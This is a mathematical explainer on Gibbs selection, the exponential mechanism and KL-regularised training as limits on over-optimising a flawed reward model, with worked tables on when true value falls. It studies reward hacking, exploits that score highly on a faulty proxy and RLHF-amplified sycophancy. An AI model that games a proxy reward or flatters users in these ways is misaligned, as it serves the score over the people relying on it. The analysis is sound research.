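# Gibbs selection and the exponential mechanism as limits on over-optimising a flawed proxy reward

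## What is Gibbs selection, and where does the exponential mechanism come from?

Gibbs selection chooses an option at random, with a probability that rises exponentially with the option's score. Privacy researchers have called it the exponential mechanism since Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar introduced it to their field in 2007. It matters for AI because AI systems usually select by scores that are imperfect stand-ins for what their designers want. A system that always takes the top-scoring option tends to pick one whose score is wrong. A random choice that favours high scores, to a degree the designer can adjust, might do less damage. Whether it does depends largely on the kinds of mistakes in the score.

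### Options, scores and errors

Suppose a system chooses from a set of options, such as draft answers, prices or plans. Before any selection, it produces option y with probability P(y), where P is the base distribution. For a language model, P is the distribution of the model's ordinary output, which papers on training often call the reference policy. The system can compute a proxy score U(y) for each option, and it selects by that score. The designer cares about the true value V(y), which the system cannot observe. The difference X(y) = U(y) − V(y) is the error, and it is positive when the proxy score is too high.

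In this example, which uses made-up numbers, a chatbot has three possible answers to a medical question. A reward model, which is a second network that developers train to predict human ratings, gives each answer a proxy score.

| Answer | P | U | V | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Thorough | 0.39 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Confident, with invented references | 0.01 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The reward model makes no error on 99% of this chatbot's ordinary answers. A developer who checked fifty of them would probably never see the third kind, the answer with invented references. Yet a system that always picks the highest-scoring answer gives that one every time. Compared with ordinary output, its average proxy score rises from 1.42 to 4 and its average true value falls from 1.38 to 0. This is over-optimisation, which means selecting so hard on the proxy that true value falls while the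 proxy score still rises.

The general tendency goes by the name of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later separated four ways in which this happens, which Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain with everyday examples. (They write V for the proxy and U for the goal, the reverse of the letters used here.)

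- Regressional: the proxy is an imperfect measure of the goal, so the top scorers owe part of their score to luck, as when a coach drafts basketball players on height alone and gets a weaker team than the heights suggested.
- Extremal: proxy and goal go together over the ordinary range of options and come apart outside it.
- Causal: proxy and goal go together for some reason that does not survive intervention, so raising the proxy does nothing for the goal, and carrying an umbrella does not bring rain.
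- Adversarial: an agent manipulates the proxy on purpose.

Reward models can fail in all of these ways. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a causal example. Being informative may make answers both longer and better, so a reward model can learn to reward length. Selecting on its score then yields longer answers of the same quality. The paper also describes the models in its experiments as too weak for adversarial strategies, and notes that its results might not hold for models that could carry them out.

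The chatbot's third answer is an extremal failure. That kind is awkward because weak selection may give no sign of it. Demski and Garrabrant think the four kinds tend to set in at successively higher levels of optimisation, in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. For the regressional kind there is at least a textbook remedy, which is to shrink each score towards the typical value in proportion to its noise, although the remedy is only as good as the statistical model behind it. For the extremal kind the natural thought is to optimise less hard, and Gibbs selection is one way of making "less hard" precise. (Quantilizers, which draw at random from the top fraction of options by score, are another.)

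### The rule

Gibbs selection draws option y with probability

G(y) = P(y)·exp(λU(y)) / Z, where Z = Σ P(y′)·exp(λU(y′)).

The sum runs over all options y′, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The inverse temperature λ ≥ 0 sets how steeply selection favours high scores. Many papers write β for either λ or 1/λ, so formulas from different papers need converting before they can be compared.

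The odds between two options show what the rule does:

G(a)/G(b) = [P(a)/P(b)]·exp(λ(U(a) − U(b))).

Selection multiplies the original odds between two options by a factor that depends only on the gap in their scores, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling λ, so readers can't learn much from a value of λ unless they know the scale of the scores. An option that the base distribution never produces stays at probability zero whatever its score.

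At λ = 0 the exponential factor is 1 for every option, so the rule returns P, the distribution of ordinary output. As λ grows without bound, the odds of the top-scoring option against any lower-scoring option go to infinity, so in the limit the rule always picks the top scorer. If several options tie for the top, they share the probability in the proportions that P gave them.

Here is one draw for the chatbot at λ = 1. The weights P·exp(λU) are 0.60 × e = 1.63 for the plain answer, 0.39 × e² = 2.88 for the thorough one and 0.01 × e⁴ = 0.55 for the one with invented references. They add up to Z = 5.06. Dividing by Z gives probabilities of 0.32, 0.57 and 0.11. A program now takes a uniform random number between 0 and 1, say 0.47. This lies above 0.32 and below 0.32 + 0.57 = 0.89, so the chatbot gives the thorough answer. Other values of λ change the odds considerably:

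| λ | Plain | Thorough | Invented references | Average U | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 1.42 | 1.38 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 1.89 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 2.99 | 0.85 |
| ∞ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Mild selection helps a little because it moves probability from the plain answer to the thorough one. But at λ = 2, the worthless answer is drawn more than half the time, up from one in a hundred before selection.

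A program can make the same draw by adding random noise to the scores, which makes the role of the randomness easier to see. When P is uniform, the program adds independent noise from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) of scale 1/λ to each score, then takes the option with the highest noisy score. This gives exactly the Gibbs probabilities, with less noise at lower temperatures. For any other P, the program first adds ln P(y)/λ to each score.

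The rule exists only if Z is finite. Z is always finite with finitely many options, but with infinitely many the sum can diverge. Authors usually exclude this case by assumption, for instance by requiring that scores have an upper bound.

### Auctions and privacy

The exponential mechanism came from a pricing problem. A seller with unlimited copies of a digital good asks people what they would pay, and wants to set the single price that brings in the most money. Bidders who know this may lie. In *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, McSherry and Talwar proposed choosing a price that depends so little on any one bid that nobody has much to gain from lying.

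Their tool was differential privacy, a standard for handling personal data. Dwork and Roth (2013), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, describe it as a promise by the data holder that taking part in an analysis will not affect the participant. Formally, a randomised procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets that differ in one person's record, no set of outcomes is more than e^ε times as likely under one data set as under the other. With ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.1. A smaller ε means more privacy and less accurate results. The same guarantee limits how much a bidder can gain by lying. Avigad (2008) explains in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, a set of slides on the McSherry and Talwar paper, that the gain is at most e^ε − 1 for a bidder whose utility lies between 0 and 1, or about 0.1 when ε = 0.1.

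Adding noise to a published number, the standard way to get differential privacy, does not work for prices. Smith (2023), in *Selection Problems, the Exponential Mechanism, and Report Noisy Max*, imagines a seller whose buyers would all pay up to $0.70 for a song. The seller earns nearly the maximum at $0.69 and nothing at $0.71. Symmetric noise around the best price would therefore leave the seller with nothing about half the time. McSherry and Talwar instead randomise the choice of price. Their mechanism scores every possible price by the revenue it would bring and draws a price with probability exponential in that score. A price of $0.71 is unlikely to be drawn because its score is zero, even though it is close to the best price.

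How steep the exponential may be depends on the sensitivity Δ, the most that a change in one person's data can change the score of any option. Writing u(y) for the score, the usual form of the mechanism is

Pr(y) ∝ exp(εu(y)/2Δ).

This is Gibbs selection with U = u, a uniform base distribution and λ = ε/(2Δ). In Smith's example the possible prices run up to $1.99, so one buyer can change the revenue at any price by at most Δ = $1.99. With ε = 1, λ is about 0.25 per dollar, and a price that earns ten dollars more than another is about 12 times as likely to be chosen.

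The 2 in the formula causes a good deal of confusion, though only λ matters for present purposes. The 2 is there because a change in one person's data can both raise an option's weight by a factor of up to e^(ε/2) and shrink Z by the same factor. McSherry and Talwar's original form has no 2. According to Avigad's slides, they drew y with probability proportional to exp(εu(y))·μ(y), where μ is a base measure over the options, and the privacy level came out as 2εΔ. In that convention λ is ε. The 2 is also unnecessary when adding a person can only push scores up, as in a poll where each reader votes for as many books as they like. An option's weight and Z then move in the same direction, and λ = ε/Δ gives the full ε-privacy. In Ted's worked example in *Choosing things privately with the exponential mechanism*, ε is ln 2, so a book one vote behind the leader has half the leader's chance of winning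 and a book three votes behind has an eighth. With the 2 left in, those fractions would be about 0.71 and 0.35. *Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity* (2019) proposes to define the mechanism by a range of the score instead of its sensitivity, which removes the question of whether to include the 2.

Privacy textbooks tend to give the base measure μ too little attention. Many presentations drop it, which amounts to using a uniform P. *On the Differential Privacy of Bayesian Inference* (2015) uses a Bayesian prior as the base measure. A language model needs a non-uniform P because almost every possible string of text is gibberish, and under a uniform P the score alone would have to prevent gibberish from being selected.

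This formula predates its use in privacy. Huang and Kannan (2012), in *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare*, match it term by term with the Gibbs measure of statistical physics, which gives the probability of finding a particle in a state of a given energy. Low energy corresponds to a high score. Machine learning researchers call the formula a softmax distribution, and Bayesian statisticians read it as a generalised update in which P is the prior and exp(λU) replaces the likelihood.

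In the auction, the score u is revenue, which is what the seller wants, and the seller gives up some of it by adding randomness for the sake of privacy. In the chatbot's case, the score is partly wrong and the randomness is supposed to help. The theorems about the mechanism's privacy and accuracy do not involve a hidden true value, so applying them to a flawed score takes a separate argument.

### The same rule as KL-regularised training

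The other route to Gibbs selection runs through the training of language models, and it needs a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. The KL divergence of a distribution Q from P is

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y)·ln(Q(y)/P(y)),

the average log ratio of new to old probability, with the average taken under Q. The unit is the nat. KL divergence is zero when Q = P and positive otherwise, because ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. (Put t = P(y)/Q(y) and average over Q.) It is infinite if Q gives any chance to an option that P never produces. For the chatbot, Gibbs selection moves 0.27 nats from P at λ = 1 and 1.97 nats at λ = 2. Always giving the answer with invented references is a move of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

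Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually do not maximise the proxy score alone. They subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the standard objective is to find the distribution Q that maximises

J(Q) = E_Q[U] − (1/λ)·KL(Q‖P),

where E_Q[U] is the average proxy score under Q. The unique maximiser is the Gibbs distribution G. To see this, take any Q with finite KL divergence from P and measure its divergence from G. Since ln G(y) = ln P(y) + λU(y) − ln Z,

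KL(Q‖G) = KL(Q‖P) − λE_Q[U] + ln Z.

Dividing by λ and rearranging gives

J(Q) = (1/λ)·ln Z − (1/λ)·KL(Q‖G).

The first term on the right does not depend on Q. The second is never positive and is zero only when Q = G. So G is the unique maximiser, and the maximum is (1/λ)·ln Z.

In the chatbot example with λ = 1, the Gibbs distribution achieves J = ln 5.06 = 1.62. This is higher than the 1.42 from leaving the model alone and the 4 − 4.61 = −0.61 from always taking the top score.

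This result is standard and appears in several literatures under different notation. Huang and Kannan prove the physicists' version, in which the Gibbs measure minimises free energy. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, state both the maximiser and the maximum value, writing η for λ. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the maximiser with a Lagrange multiplier, writing β for 1/λ.

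It follows that the ideal optimum of training with a KL penalty of weight 1/λ is Gibbs selection at inverse temperature λ, so any result about one also holds for the other. However, Fan points out that the algorithms used in practice optimise surrogate objectives that only approximate J. A trained model may therefore be some way from G, and a guarantee for G applies to the model only to the extent that training has brought it close to G.

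The proof also implies that Gibbs selection achieves the highest average proxy score possible for its KL divergence from P. If another distribution had a higher average proxy score and were no further from P, it would have a higher J than G, which is impossible. But the proxy score is true value plus error, and the proof doesn't use V, so Gibbs selection raises the score through error just as efficiently as through value. Where error offers the largest gains in score for a given KL divergence, as with the chatbot's third answer, Gibbs selection increases error.

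### What a limit could mean

The claim that Gibbs selection limits over-optimisation can mean at least three things.

A limit can mean a cap on movement from P. At a given λ, the KL divergence from P stays below a stated number, or no option's probability grows by more than a factor M, the density cap. A designer can check this from P, U and λ without knowing anything about true value, so a cap alone doesn't guarantee anything about true value. At λ = 2, the chatbot's KL divergence from P is 1.97 nats and no answer is more than 54 times as likely as under P, but its average true value has still dropped from 1.38 to 0.85.

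A second meaning is a floor on true value, where the average of V under G is at least some stated level, such as the average under P minus a known amount. This floor requires an assumption about the error, because if we know only U and P, we can't rule out that a high-scoring option is catastrophic. If V has no lower limit, even a small probability of that option can make the average arbitrarily low.

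The most demanding reading is that true value never falls as λ rises. This would also give a floor, since the average of V could never drop below its level at λ = 0, and a designer could raise λ without risking a loss. The chatbot fails this test because its average true value peaks near λ = 0.75 and then declines. Even a rule that passed might not improve true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a strong Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising the proxy harms the goal, from a weak one, under which it is merely useless. A guarantee that true value never falls rules out the strong law but still allows the weak one, in which the proxy score climbs while true value stays flat.

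## What happens to true value as the temperature falls?

Lowering the temperature means raising λ. As λ rises, the average proxy score never falls, and average true value falls exactly when its covariance with the proxy score is negative.

### Two identities

Write E_λ for an average under Gibbs selection at inverse temperature λ, so that E_0 is an average under P. Since ln G(y) = ln P(y) + λU(y) − ln Z, and ln Z grows at the rate E_λ[U],

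d ln G(y)/dλ = U(y) − E_λ[U].

An option gains probability while its score is above the current average and loses probability once the average has overtaken it. Now take any quantity g(y) that does not itself depend on λ, multiply both sides by G(y)·g(y) and sum over the options:

dE_λ[g]/dλ = Σ G(y)·(U(y) − E_λ[U])·g(y) = Cov_λ(U, g).

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this for any bounded g. Putting g = U and then g = V gives the two identities:

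dE_λ[U]/dλ = Var_λ(U) ≥ 0

dE_λ[V]/dλ = Cov_λ(U, V).

As λ increases, the mean proxy score rises at rate Var_λ(U), which is positive unless every option with positive probability has the same score. A developer who watches only the proxy therefore sees improvement at every λ. Mean true value changes at rate Cov_λ(U, V), which can be negative. Dividing this rate by the first gives Cov_λ(U, V)/Var_λ(U), the slope of the least-squares line of V on U. That slope is the true value gained per extra unit of proxy score, and over-optimisation begins where it turns negative.

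The subscript λ means that the covariance is taken under the current distribution, which selection has already changed. A positive covariance under P therefore guarantees only that sufficiently weak selection increases expected true value.

The second identity also shows how much error the rule can tolerate. Because U = V + X,

Cov_λ(U, V) = Var_λ(V) + Cov_λ(V, X).

True value falls only if the error tends to be higher where true value is lower, and strongly enough to outweigh the variance of V, so large errors alone are not sufficient to reduce it.

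### A worked example with three types of option

Suppose a system's options come in three types. Ordinary options have a proxy score and a true value of 0. Good options have a proxy score and a true value of 1. Exploits score 2 because of a fault in the proxy, but their true value is −10.

| Type | P | U | V | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.900 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.099 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
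| Exploit | 0.001 | 2 | −10 | 12 |

Gibbs selection then gives the following probabilities and averages:

| λ | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | E[U] | E[V] | Cov(U, V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.089 | 0.070 |
| 1 | 0.765 | 0.229 | 0.006 | 0.241 | 0.166 | 0.063 |
| 1.4 | 0.683 | 0.305 | 0.012 | 0.330 | 0.180 | −0.004 |
| 2 | 0.534 | 0.434 | 0.032 | 0.499 | 0.110 | −0.269 |
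| 3 | 0.273 | 0.604 | 0.123 | 0.849 | −0.621 | −1.32 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.391 | 0.586 | 1.562 | −5.46 | −2.79 |

As λ rises, true value doubles to a peak at λ = 1.38 and then collapses towards −10. The position of the peak follows from the first formula. At λ = 1.4, just past the peak, the average score is 0.33, so the probability of a good option grows at a relative rate of 1 − 0.33 = 0.67, and that of an exploit at 2 − 0.33 = 1.67. Good options make up 0.305 of the draws and have a true value of 1 each, so their growth adds 0.305 × 0.67 = 0.204 to true value per unit of λ. Exploits make up 0.0125 of the draws and have a true value of −10 each, so their growth subtracts 0.0125 × 1.67 × 10 = 0.208. The gain and loss nearly cancel, whereas at λ = 0 the gain was 0.089 and the loss only 0.019.

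When true value peaks, exploits make up only about one draw in eighty. True value starts to fall while they are still rare because each exploit lowers it by ten times as much as a good option raises it, and the share of exploits grows faster. The proxy score doesn't reveal this decline, since it rises from 0.33 to 1.56 between λ = 1.4 and λ = 5 while true value falls by more than 5.

The point where true value starts to fall is not the point where selection becomes worse than no selection. For the total change from P, Shapira and colleagues give an exact formula,

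E_λ[V] − E_0[V] = Cov_P(V, exp(λU))/Z,

where the covariance is under the base distribution but involves the exponential weight instead of the score. In the example this turns negative at about λ = 2.07. Between 1.38 and 2.07 the system is past its best but still ahead of its ordinary output.

Shapira and colleagues developed these formulas to study sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with a user's false belief. They set g to 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that corrects the user. Weak selection then increases sycophancy if agreeing answers have the higher average score, but strong selection can reverse this. In their example, agreeing answers always score 1, while correcting answers usually score 0 and occasionally score some larger number R. If R = 3 and one correcting answer in a hundred receives it, the average correcting answer scores only 0.03, so sycophancy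 rises at first. It peaks at about λ = 1.3, and beyond λ = 2.25 it is lower than under P, because selection now strongly favours the rare high-scoring corrections. The reversal is welcome here, but it has the same cause as the collapse above, which is that extreme scores come to matter more than averages as λ grows.

### When true value never turns down

A different kind of error gives a completely different curve. Suppose true value and error are independent under P and both have Gaussian distributions with mean zero, with variances σ_V² and σ_X². The Gibbs weight splits into two factors, exp(λU) = exp(λV)·exp(λX), so selection shifts V and X separately. Multiplying a Gaussian density by exp(λv) moves its mean up by λ times its variance and leaves the variance alone. Hence

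E_λ[V] = λσ_V² and E_λ[U] = λ(σ_V² + σ_X²).

True value rises linearly with λ, without limit. If the error has nine times the variance of true value, nine tenths of the increase in score is error, but the remaining tenth is a real gain at every λ. The KL divergence grows with the square of that gain, so with σ_V² = 1 and σ_X² = 9, reaching a true value of λ takes 5λ² nats.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* derives the same fraction, σ_V²/(σ_V² + σ_X²), for the genuine share of an increase in score. By its argument, true value would keep rising with the proxy if independent noise were the only problem. True value fell in its experiments, so either the noise violated the derivation's assumptions or another kind of Goodhart failure occurred.

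If V and X are independent under P, true value does not fall as the temperature falls, even when the distributions are not Gaussian. The weight factorises in the same way, so V and X stay independent under G and their covariance remains zero. The second identity then reduces to dE_λ[V]/dλ = Var_λ(V), which is never negative wherever Z is finite. Showing that true value rises without limit requires further assumptions. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove it for independent, light-tailed V and X when V has no upper bound and the proxy score has a continuous distribution. They also write that independence "seems to be violated in practice".

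Some dependence between V and X is harmless. If they are jointly Gaussian with covariance c, then E_λ[V] changes at the constant rate σ_V² + c as λ increases, because the selection shifts Gaussian means without changing variances or covariances. E_λ[V] may fall steadily, but it can't rise and then fall. It always rises if σ_V² exceeds σ_X², since c can't be lower than −σ_Vσ_X. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) derives the same condition for options whose proxy score exceeds a rising threshold.

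So in the Gaussian case, a developer could measure the covariance on ordinary output and know the whole curve. Relying on that measurement in other cases is dangerous. In the three-type example, the covariance is positive on ordinary output, at 0.070, but is −1.32 at λ = 3.

### Can true value turn more than once?

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state a theorem that would make the curve's shape fairly predictable. It covers families of distributions in which raising a parameter always shifts the odds towards higher scores, as raising λ does under Gibbs selection. For any bounded, non-negative true value, the theorem says, average true value either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. (Non-negativity costs nothing, because one can add a constant to V.) That leaves four regimes:

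| Regime | True value under weak selection | Under strong selection |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | rises | rises |
| Reward hacking | rises | falls |
| Reward grokking | falls | rises |
| Immediate decline | falls | falls |

The three-type example is a case of reward hacking, and the independent Gaussian example is a case of monotonic improvement, although the theorem doesn't strictly cover the Gaussian example because its true value is unbounded.

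The theorem is too strong as stated, because the following case meets its hypotheses but violates its conclusion. Suppose the possible scores are k = 0, 1, 2, 3, with base probabilities proportional to exp(−5k²) and true values 1, 2, 0, 3. The Gibbs weights are exp(λk − 5k²), so as λ rises, each score in turn has nearly all the probability.

| λ | Most likely score | Its probability | E[V] |
|---|---|---|---|
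| 0 | 0 | 0.993 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.987 | 1.98 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.987 | 0.03 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.993 | 2.98 |

True value rises, falls and rises again.

The proof misapplies a result by the mathematician Samuel Karlin. For Gibbs selection, the derivative of true value is the average of V·(U − E_λ[U]). If V is non-negative, this product changes sign only once as the score rises, at the current average score. Karlin's result says that when a function is averaged over a suitable family of distributions, the average changes sign no more often as the parameter varies than the function itself does. The proof concludes that the derivative changes sign at most once. But *The EM Algorithm is Adaptively-Optimal for Unbalanced Symmetric Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) states the result for a single fixed function. The function in the proof contains E_λ[U], which changes with λ, so the result does not apply.

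The paper's main analysis also assumes that proxy scores are uniform between 0 and 1 under P, which isn't true in the case above. The theorem fails even with that assumption. Suppose true value is 0 for most options, 2 in the top tenth by score, 0 again in the top thousandth and 3 in the top hundred-thousandth. Best-of-n, which draws n options and keeps the highest-scoring one, then gives an average true value of about 0.20 at n = 1, 1.89 at n = 50, 0.29 at n = 10,000 and 3.00 at n = 1,000,000. Gibbs selection at λ = 50, 10,000 and 1,000,000 gives nearly the same averages as best-of-n at those values of n.

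A corrected theorem needs a condition on true value. Let v(u) be the average true value, under P, of the options that score u. Gibbs selection treats options with equal scores alike, so v stays the same at every λ, and E_λ[V] is just the average of v(U). The condition is that v changes direction at most once as the score rises. The proof then takes three steps:

1. For any level c, the fixed function v(u) − c changes sign at most twice.
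2. Its average, E_λ[V] − c, therefore changes sign at most twice as λ varies. This follows from a lemma of Brown and colleagues (1981), which *Growth-Optimal E-Variables and an extension to the multivariate Csiszár-Sanov-Chernoff Theorem* (2024) uses for families of exactly this exponential form.
3. A curve that turned twice would cross some level three times, so E_λ[V] turns at most once. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) uses the same count of crossings to define what it means to have at most one local extremum.

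The original theorem's condition on the family of distributions is also too weak. It requires total positivity of order 2, which is enough to control one sign change, but step 2 has to control two. Gibbs selection meets the stronger requirement because its weights have the form e^{xy}, which is totally positive of every order (*The classification of term structure shapes in the two-factor Vasicek model*, 2019).

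In the three-type example, v takes the values 0, 1 and −10. It changes direction once, which is why the example has a single peak. In the counterexample, v takes the values 1, 2, 0 and 3, so it changes direction twice.

The rule for telling the regimes apart also needs correcting. Khalaf and colleagues identify the regime from the slope of true value at the lowest and highest scores. The slope at the top does determine what happens under very strong selection. But selection starts from P, which is spread over all the scores, so the correct test for weak selection is the sign of Cov_P(U, V), not the slope at the bottom. For example, if scores are uniform, true value could climb from 0 to 1 over the lowest tenth of scores, then decline steadily to 0. By their rule, this is reward hacking, but the covariance under P is −0.067 and true value falls from the start.

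How often v changes direction only once for real proxies has to be measured. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence from simulated decision problems small enough to solve exactly, such as navigating a grid. The researchers trained agents on deliberately distorted versions of a true reward and varied the strength of optimisation. One of their two methods chooses each action with probability exponential in its long-run proxy value, which is Gibbs selection over actions with a uniform base distribution. True reward typically rose throughout or rose and then fell, and it dropped in 19.3% of the experiments. That percentage depends on how they generated the problems and the distortions, so it isn't an estimate of the rate for reward models.

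Their explanation for the drops allows for more than one turning point, though. An agent can achieve only certain combinations of visits to states and actions, and these form a solid with flat faces. Optimisation moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest until it meets a face, then has to turn and follow it. True reward may well keep rising after the turn, but it could start to fall at each new face.

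### What a finite temperature achieves

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, separates the helpful part of selection from the harmful part. In the notation used here, Gibbs selection multiplies the probability of each level of true value v by two factors, up to a constant:

exp(λv) × (the average of exp(λX) among options with true value v).

The first factor favours better options. The second depends on the error and can dominate as λ grows. At λ = 1.4, the first factor for the exploits is about 0.0000008 and the second is about 20 million, so their weight rises sixteenfold even though they are by far the worst options. When developers cannot avoid training on a faulty reward, Gans recommends a stronger KL penalty, which means a lower λ, to limit this amplification.

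Gibbs selection does limit over-optimisation, and so does making exploits rarer. If the exploits in the example had a base probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.001, with ordinary options making up the difference, true value would peak at λ = 3.07 instead of 1.38, and its peak would be 0.54 instead of 0.18. That is a substantial improvement, but the tenfold reduction in exploits moves the peak by less than two units of λ, and true value still falls towards −10 after it.

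No positive λ is safe for every error. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) argues that weaker selection slows the movement of probability into a region of inputs where the proxy misleads, but that without some information correlated with the region, it can't guarantee that the movement stops or reverses. In the three-type example, suppose the true value of an exploit changes from −10 to −100 while P and U stay the same. The covariance under P is then about −0.10, so even the weakest selection lowers average true value. At λ = 1.4, the change reduces it from 0.180 to −0.94.

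## What do the privacy guarantees say about errors in the score?

Several theorems from privacy research limit how much the outcome of Gibbs selection can change when one person's data change. The theorems hold for any score, and their proofs rely only on the scores before and after the change being close, so they also apply to a proxy score that is close to the true value.

### When the score is nearly right everywhere

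Suppose two scores U and U′ differ by at most δ on every option. Let G and G′ be the Gibbs distributions they produce from the same base distribution at the same λ. For any option y,

G(y)/G′(y) = exp(λ(U(y) − U′(y)))·(Z′/Z).

The exponential is at most exp(λδ). Every term in the sum Z′ is at most exp(λδ) times the matching term in Z, so Z′/Z is at most exp(λδ) as well. Hence

G(y) ≤ exp(2λδ)·G′(y),

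and the same holds with G and G′ exchanged. Adding up over options extends the bound to any set of them. In the privacy setting, δ is the sensitivity Δ, and λ = ε/(2Δ) gives the familiar factor e^ε. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF*, prove the bound for any base distribution and conclude that a KL penalty provides some privacy without any added noise.

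When U′ is the true value V and the proxy's error is at most δ in either direction, selection on the proxy picks any option at most exp(2λδ) times as often as selection on V would. With δ = 0.05 and λ = 10, the factor is e, or about 2.7. A disastrous option that selection on V would pick once in a million draws then comes up at most about 2.7 times in a million. At the same δ, the factor grows exponentially with λ, to about 148 at λ = 50 and about 22,000 at λ = 100.

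Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the selection probabilities, so only the spread of the error matters. The error can change an answer's probability by a factor of at most exp(λ(X_max − X_min)). For the chatbot with the invented references, the error runs from 0 to 4, so at λ = 1 the bound is e⁴, or about 55. Selection on true value would give the answer with invented references 0.22% of the time, while selection on the proxy gives it 10.8% of the time, 49 times as often. This increase is close to the maximum the bound allows, so the bound is nearly tight here but doesn't prevent the failure.

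The guarantee has a worse problem, which is that a system that always takes the top score doesn't need it. Let a be the option with the highest proxy score and b the option with the highest true value. If the error never exceeds δ, then

V(a) ≥ U(a) − δ ≥ U(b) − δ ≥ V(b) − 2δ.

Plain maximisation therefore loses at most 2δ of true value, or 0.1 in the example, whatever the base distribution. Gibbs selection can lose much more. Suppose one option in a million has a true value of 1 and the rest have 0, the base distribution is uniform and the score contains no error. At λ = 10, Gibbs selection picks the good option only 2.2% of the time, whereas maximisation always picks it, even with errors of up to 0.05. So the guarantee applies when errors are bounded by a small δ, and plain maximisation already loses little in that case.

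Gibbs selection does stabilise the choice itself. Under maximisation, a tiny change in the scores can move all the probability from one option to another that scores almost the same. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves that an entropy bonus, which amounts to a KL penalty with a uniform base distribution, removes such jumps. The best policy is then unique, and it changes at most in proportion to the change in reward. This stability is useful if predictable behaviour matters for its own sake, but it adds little to true value, because when errors are small the options that swap places are almost equally good.

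Zhang and colleagues also prove a weaker bound for scores that change a great deal on some options, provided that the rule picks those options with low total probability. That sounds closer to the case of rare exploits. But a designer who wanted to use it would first have to show that the system seldom picks the exploits, and that is the point in dispute. (Errors that are small on average but large somewhere need separate treatment.)

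### A theorem about finding high scores

The exponential mechanism also comes with an accuracy theorem. With |R| options and a uniform base distribution, the score of the chosen option is within

(ln|R| + t)/λ

of the highest score with probability at least 1 − exp(−t), for any t > 0. The proof takes a few lines. Call an option bad if its score falls short of the maximum by more than that amount. Each bad option has a weight of at most exp(λU_max)·exp(−t)/|R|, and there are fewer than |R| of them, so together they weigh less than exp(λU_max)·exp(−t). The top-scoring option alone weighs exp(λU_max), so the bad options have a total probability below exp(−t).

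This is good news for privacy researchers. In *Differential Privacy II*, Smith and Ullman (2021) give the example of a class voting on a name for its mascot. With 100 candidate names and ε = 0.5, λ is 0.25 and the chosen name is within about 37 votes of the most popular one with 99% probability. Adding ordinary privacy noise to all the vote counts would change each by about 200 votes. Smith and Ullman also show that the average shortfall is at most (ln|R| + 1)/λ.

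In the mascot vote, the score is what the class wants to maximise. When the score is flawed, the theorem should be read as a warning, because a rule that reliably finds near-top scores will also find exploits if they score highest. Suppose a system chooses among a million answers with scores between 0 and 1. One answer is an exploit with a proxy score of 1 and a true value of 0. Each of the others has a proxy score of 0.8 and a true value of 0.8.

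| | λ = 10 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest shortfall in score, with 99% probability | 1.84 | 0.18 |
| Actual chance of picking the exploit | 7 in a million | 99.8% |
| Average true value | 0.80 | 0.002 |

At λ = 10 the theorem guarantees nothing, because its bound of 1.84 is larger than the whole range of scores. At λ = 100 it guarantees a score above 0.81 at least 99% of the time. Only the exploit scores that high, so the system must pick the exploit at least 99% of the time. The exploit's probability rises fairly abruptly, from 14% at λ = 60 to 90% at λ = 80.

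At λ = 10, selection is too weak to find any single option among a million, so the low chance of picking the exploit is not evidence that the rule is cautious. If the option with a score of 1 were a brilliant answer instead of an exploit, the system would pick it just as rarely.

For other base distributions, the same proof works with ln(1/P(y*)) in place of ln|R|, where y* is the top-scoring option. As in the three-type example, making the exploit rarer only delays the failure. Here, if the exploit is a thousand times rarer, the λ at which it makes up half the draws rises from about 69 to about 104.

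### How much one rater can change

Privacy does protect against errors that come from a few people. Suppose an answer's proxy score is the average of ratings between 0 and 1, one from each of n raters. A single rater can change any score by at most 1/n, so the stability bound limits the change in any answer's probability to a factor of exp(2λ/n). With 1,000 raters and λ = 100, that factor is e^0.2, or about 1.22.

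The bounds for several people multiply. Roth (2014), in *Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions*, notes that k people acting together can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most exp(kε). So ten of the 1,000 raters can make an answer at most 7.4 times as likely. For fifty raters the factor is about 22,000, which is too weak a bound to be useful.

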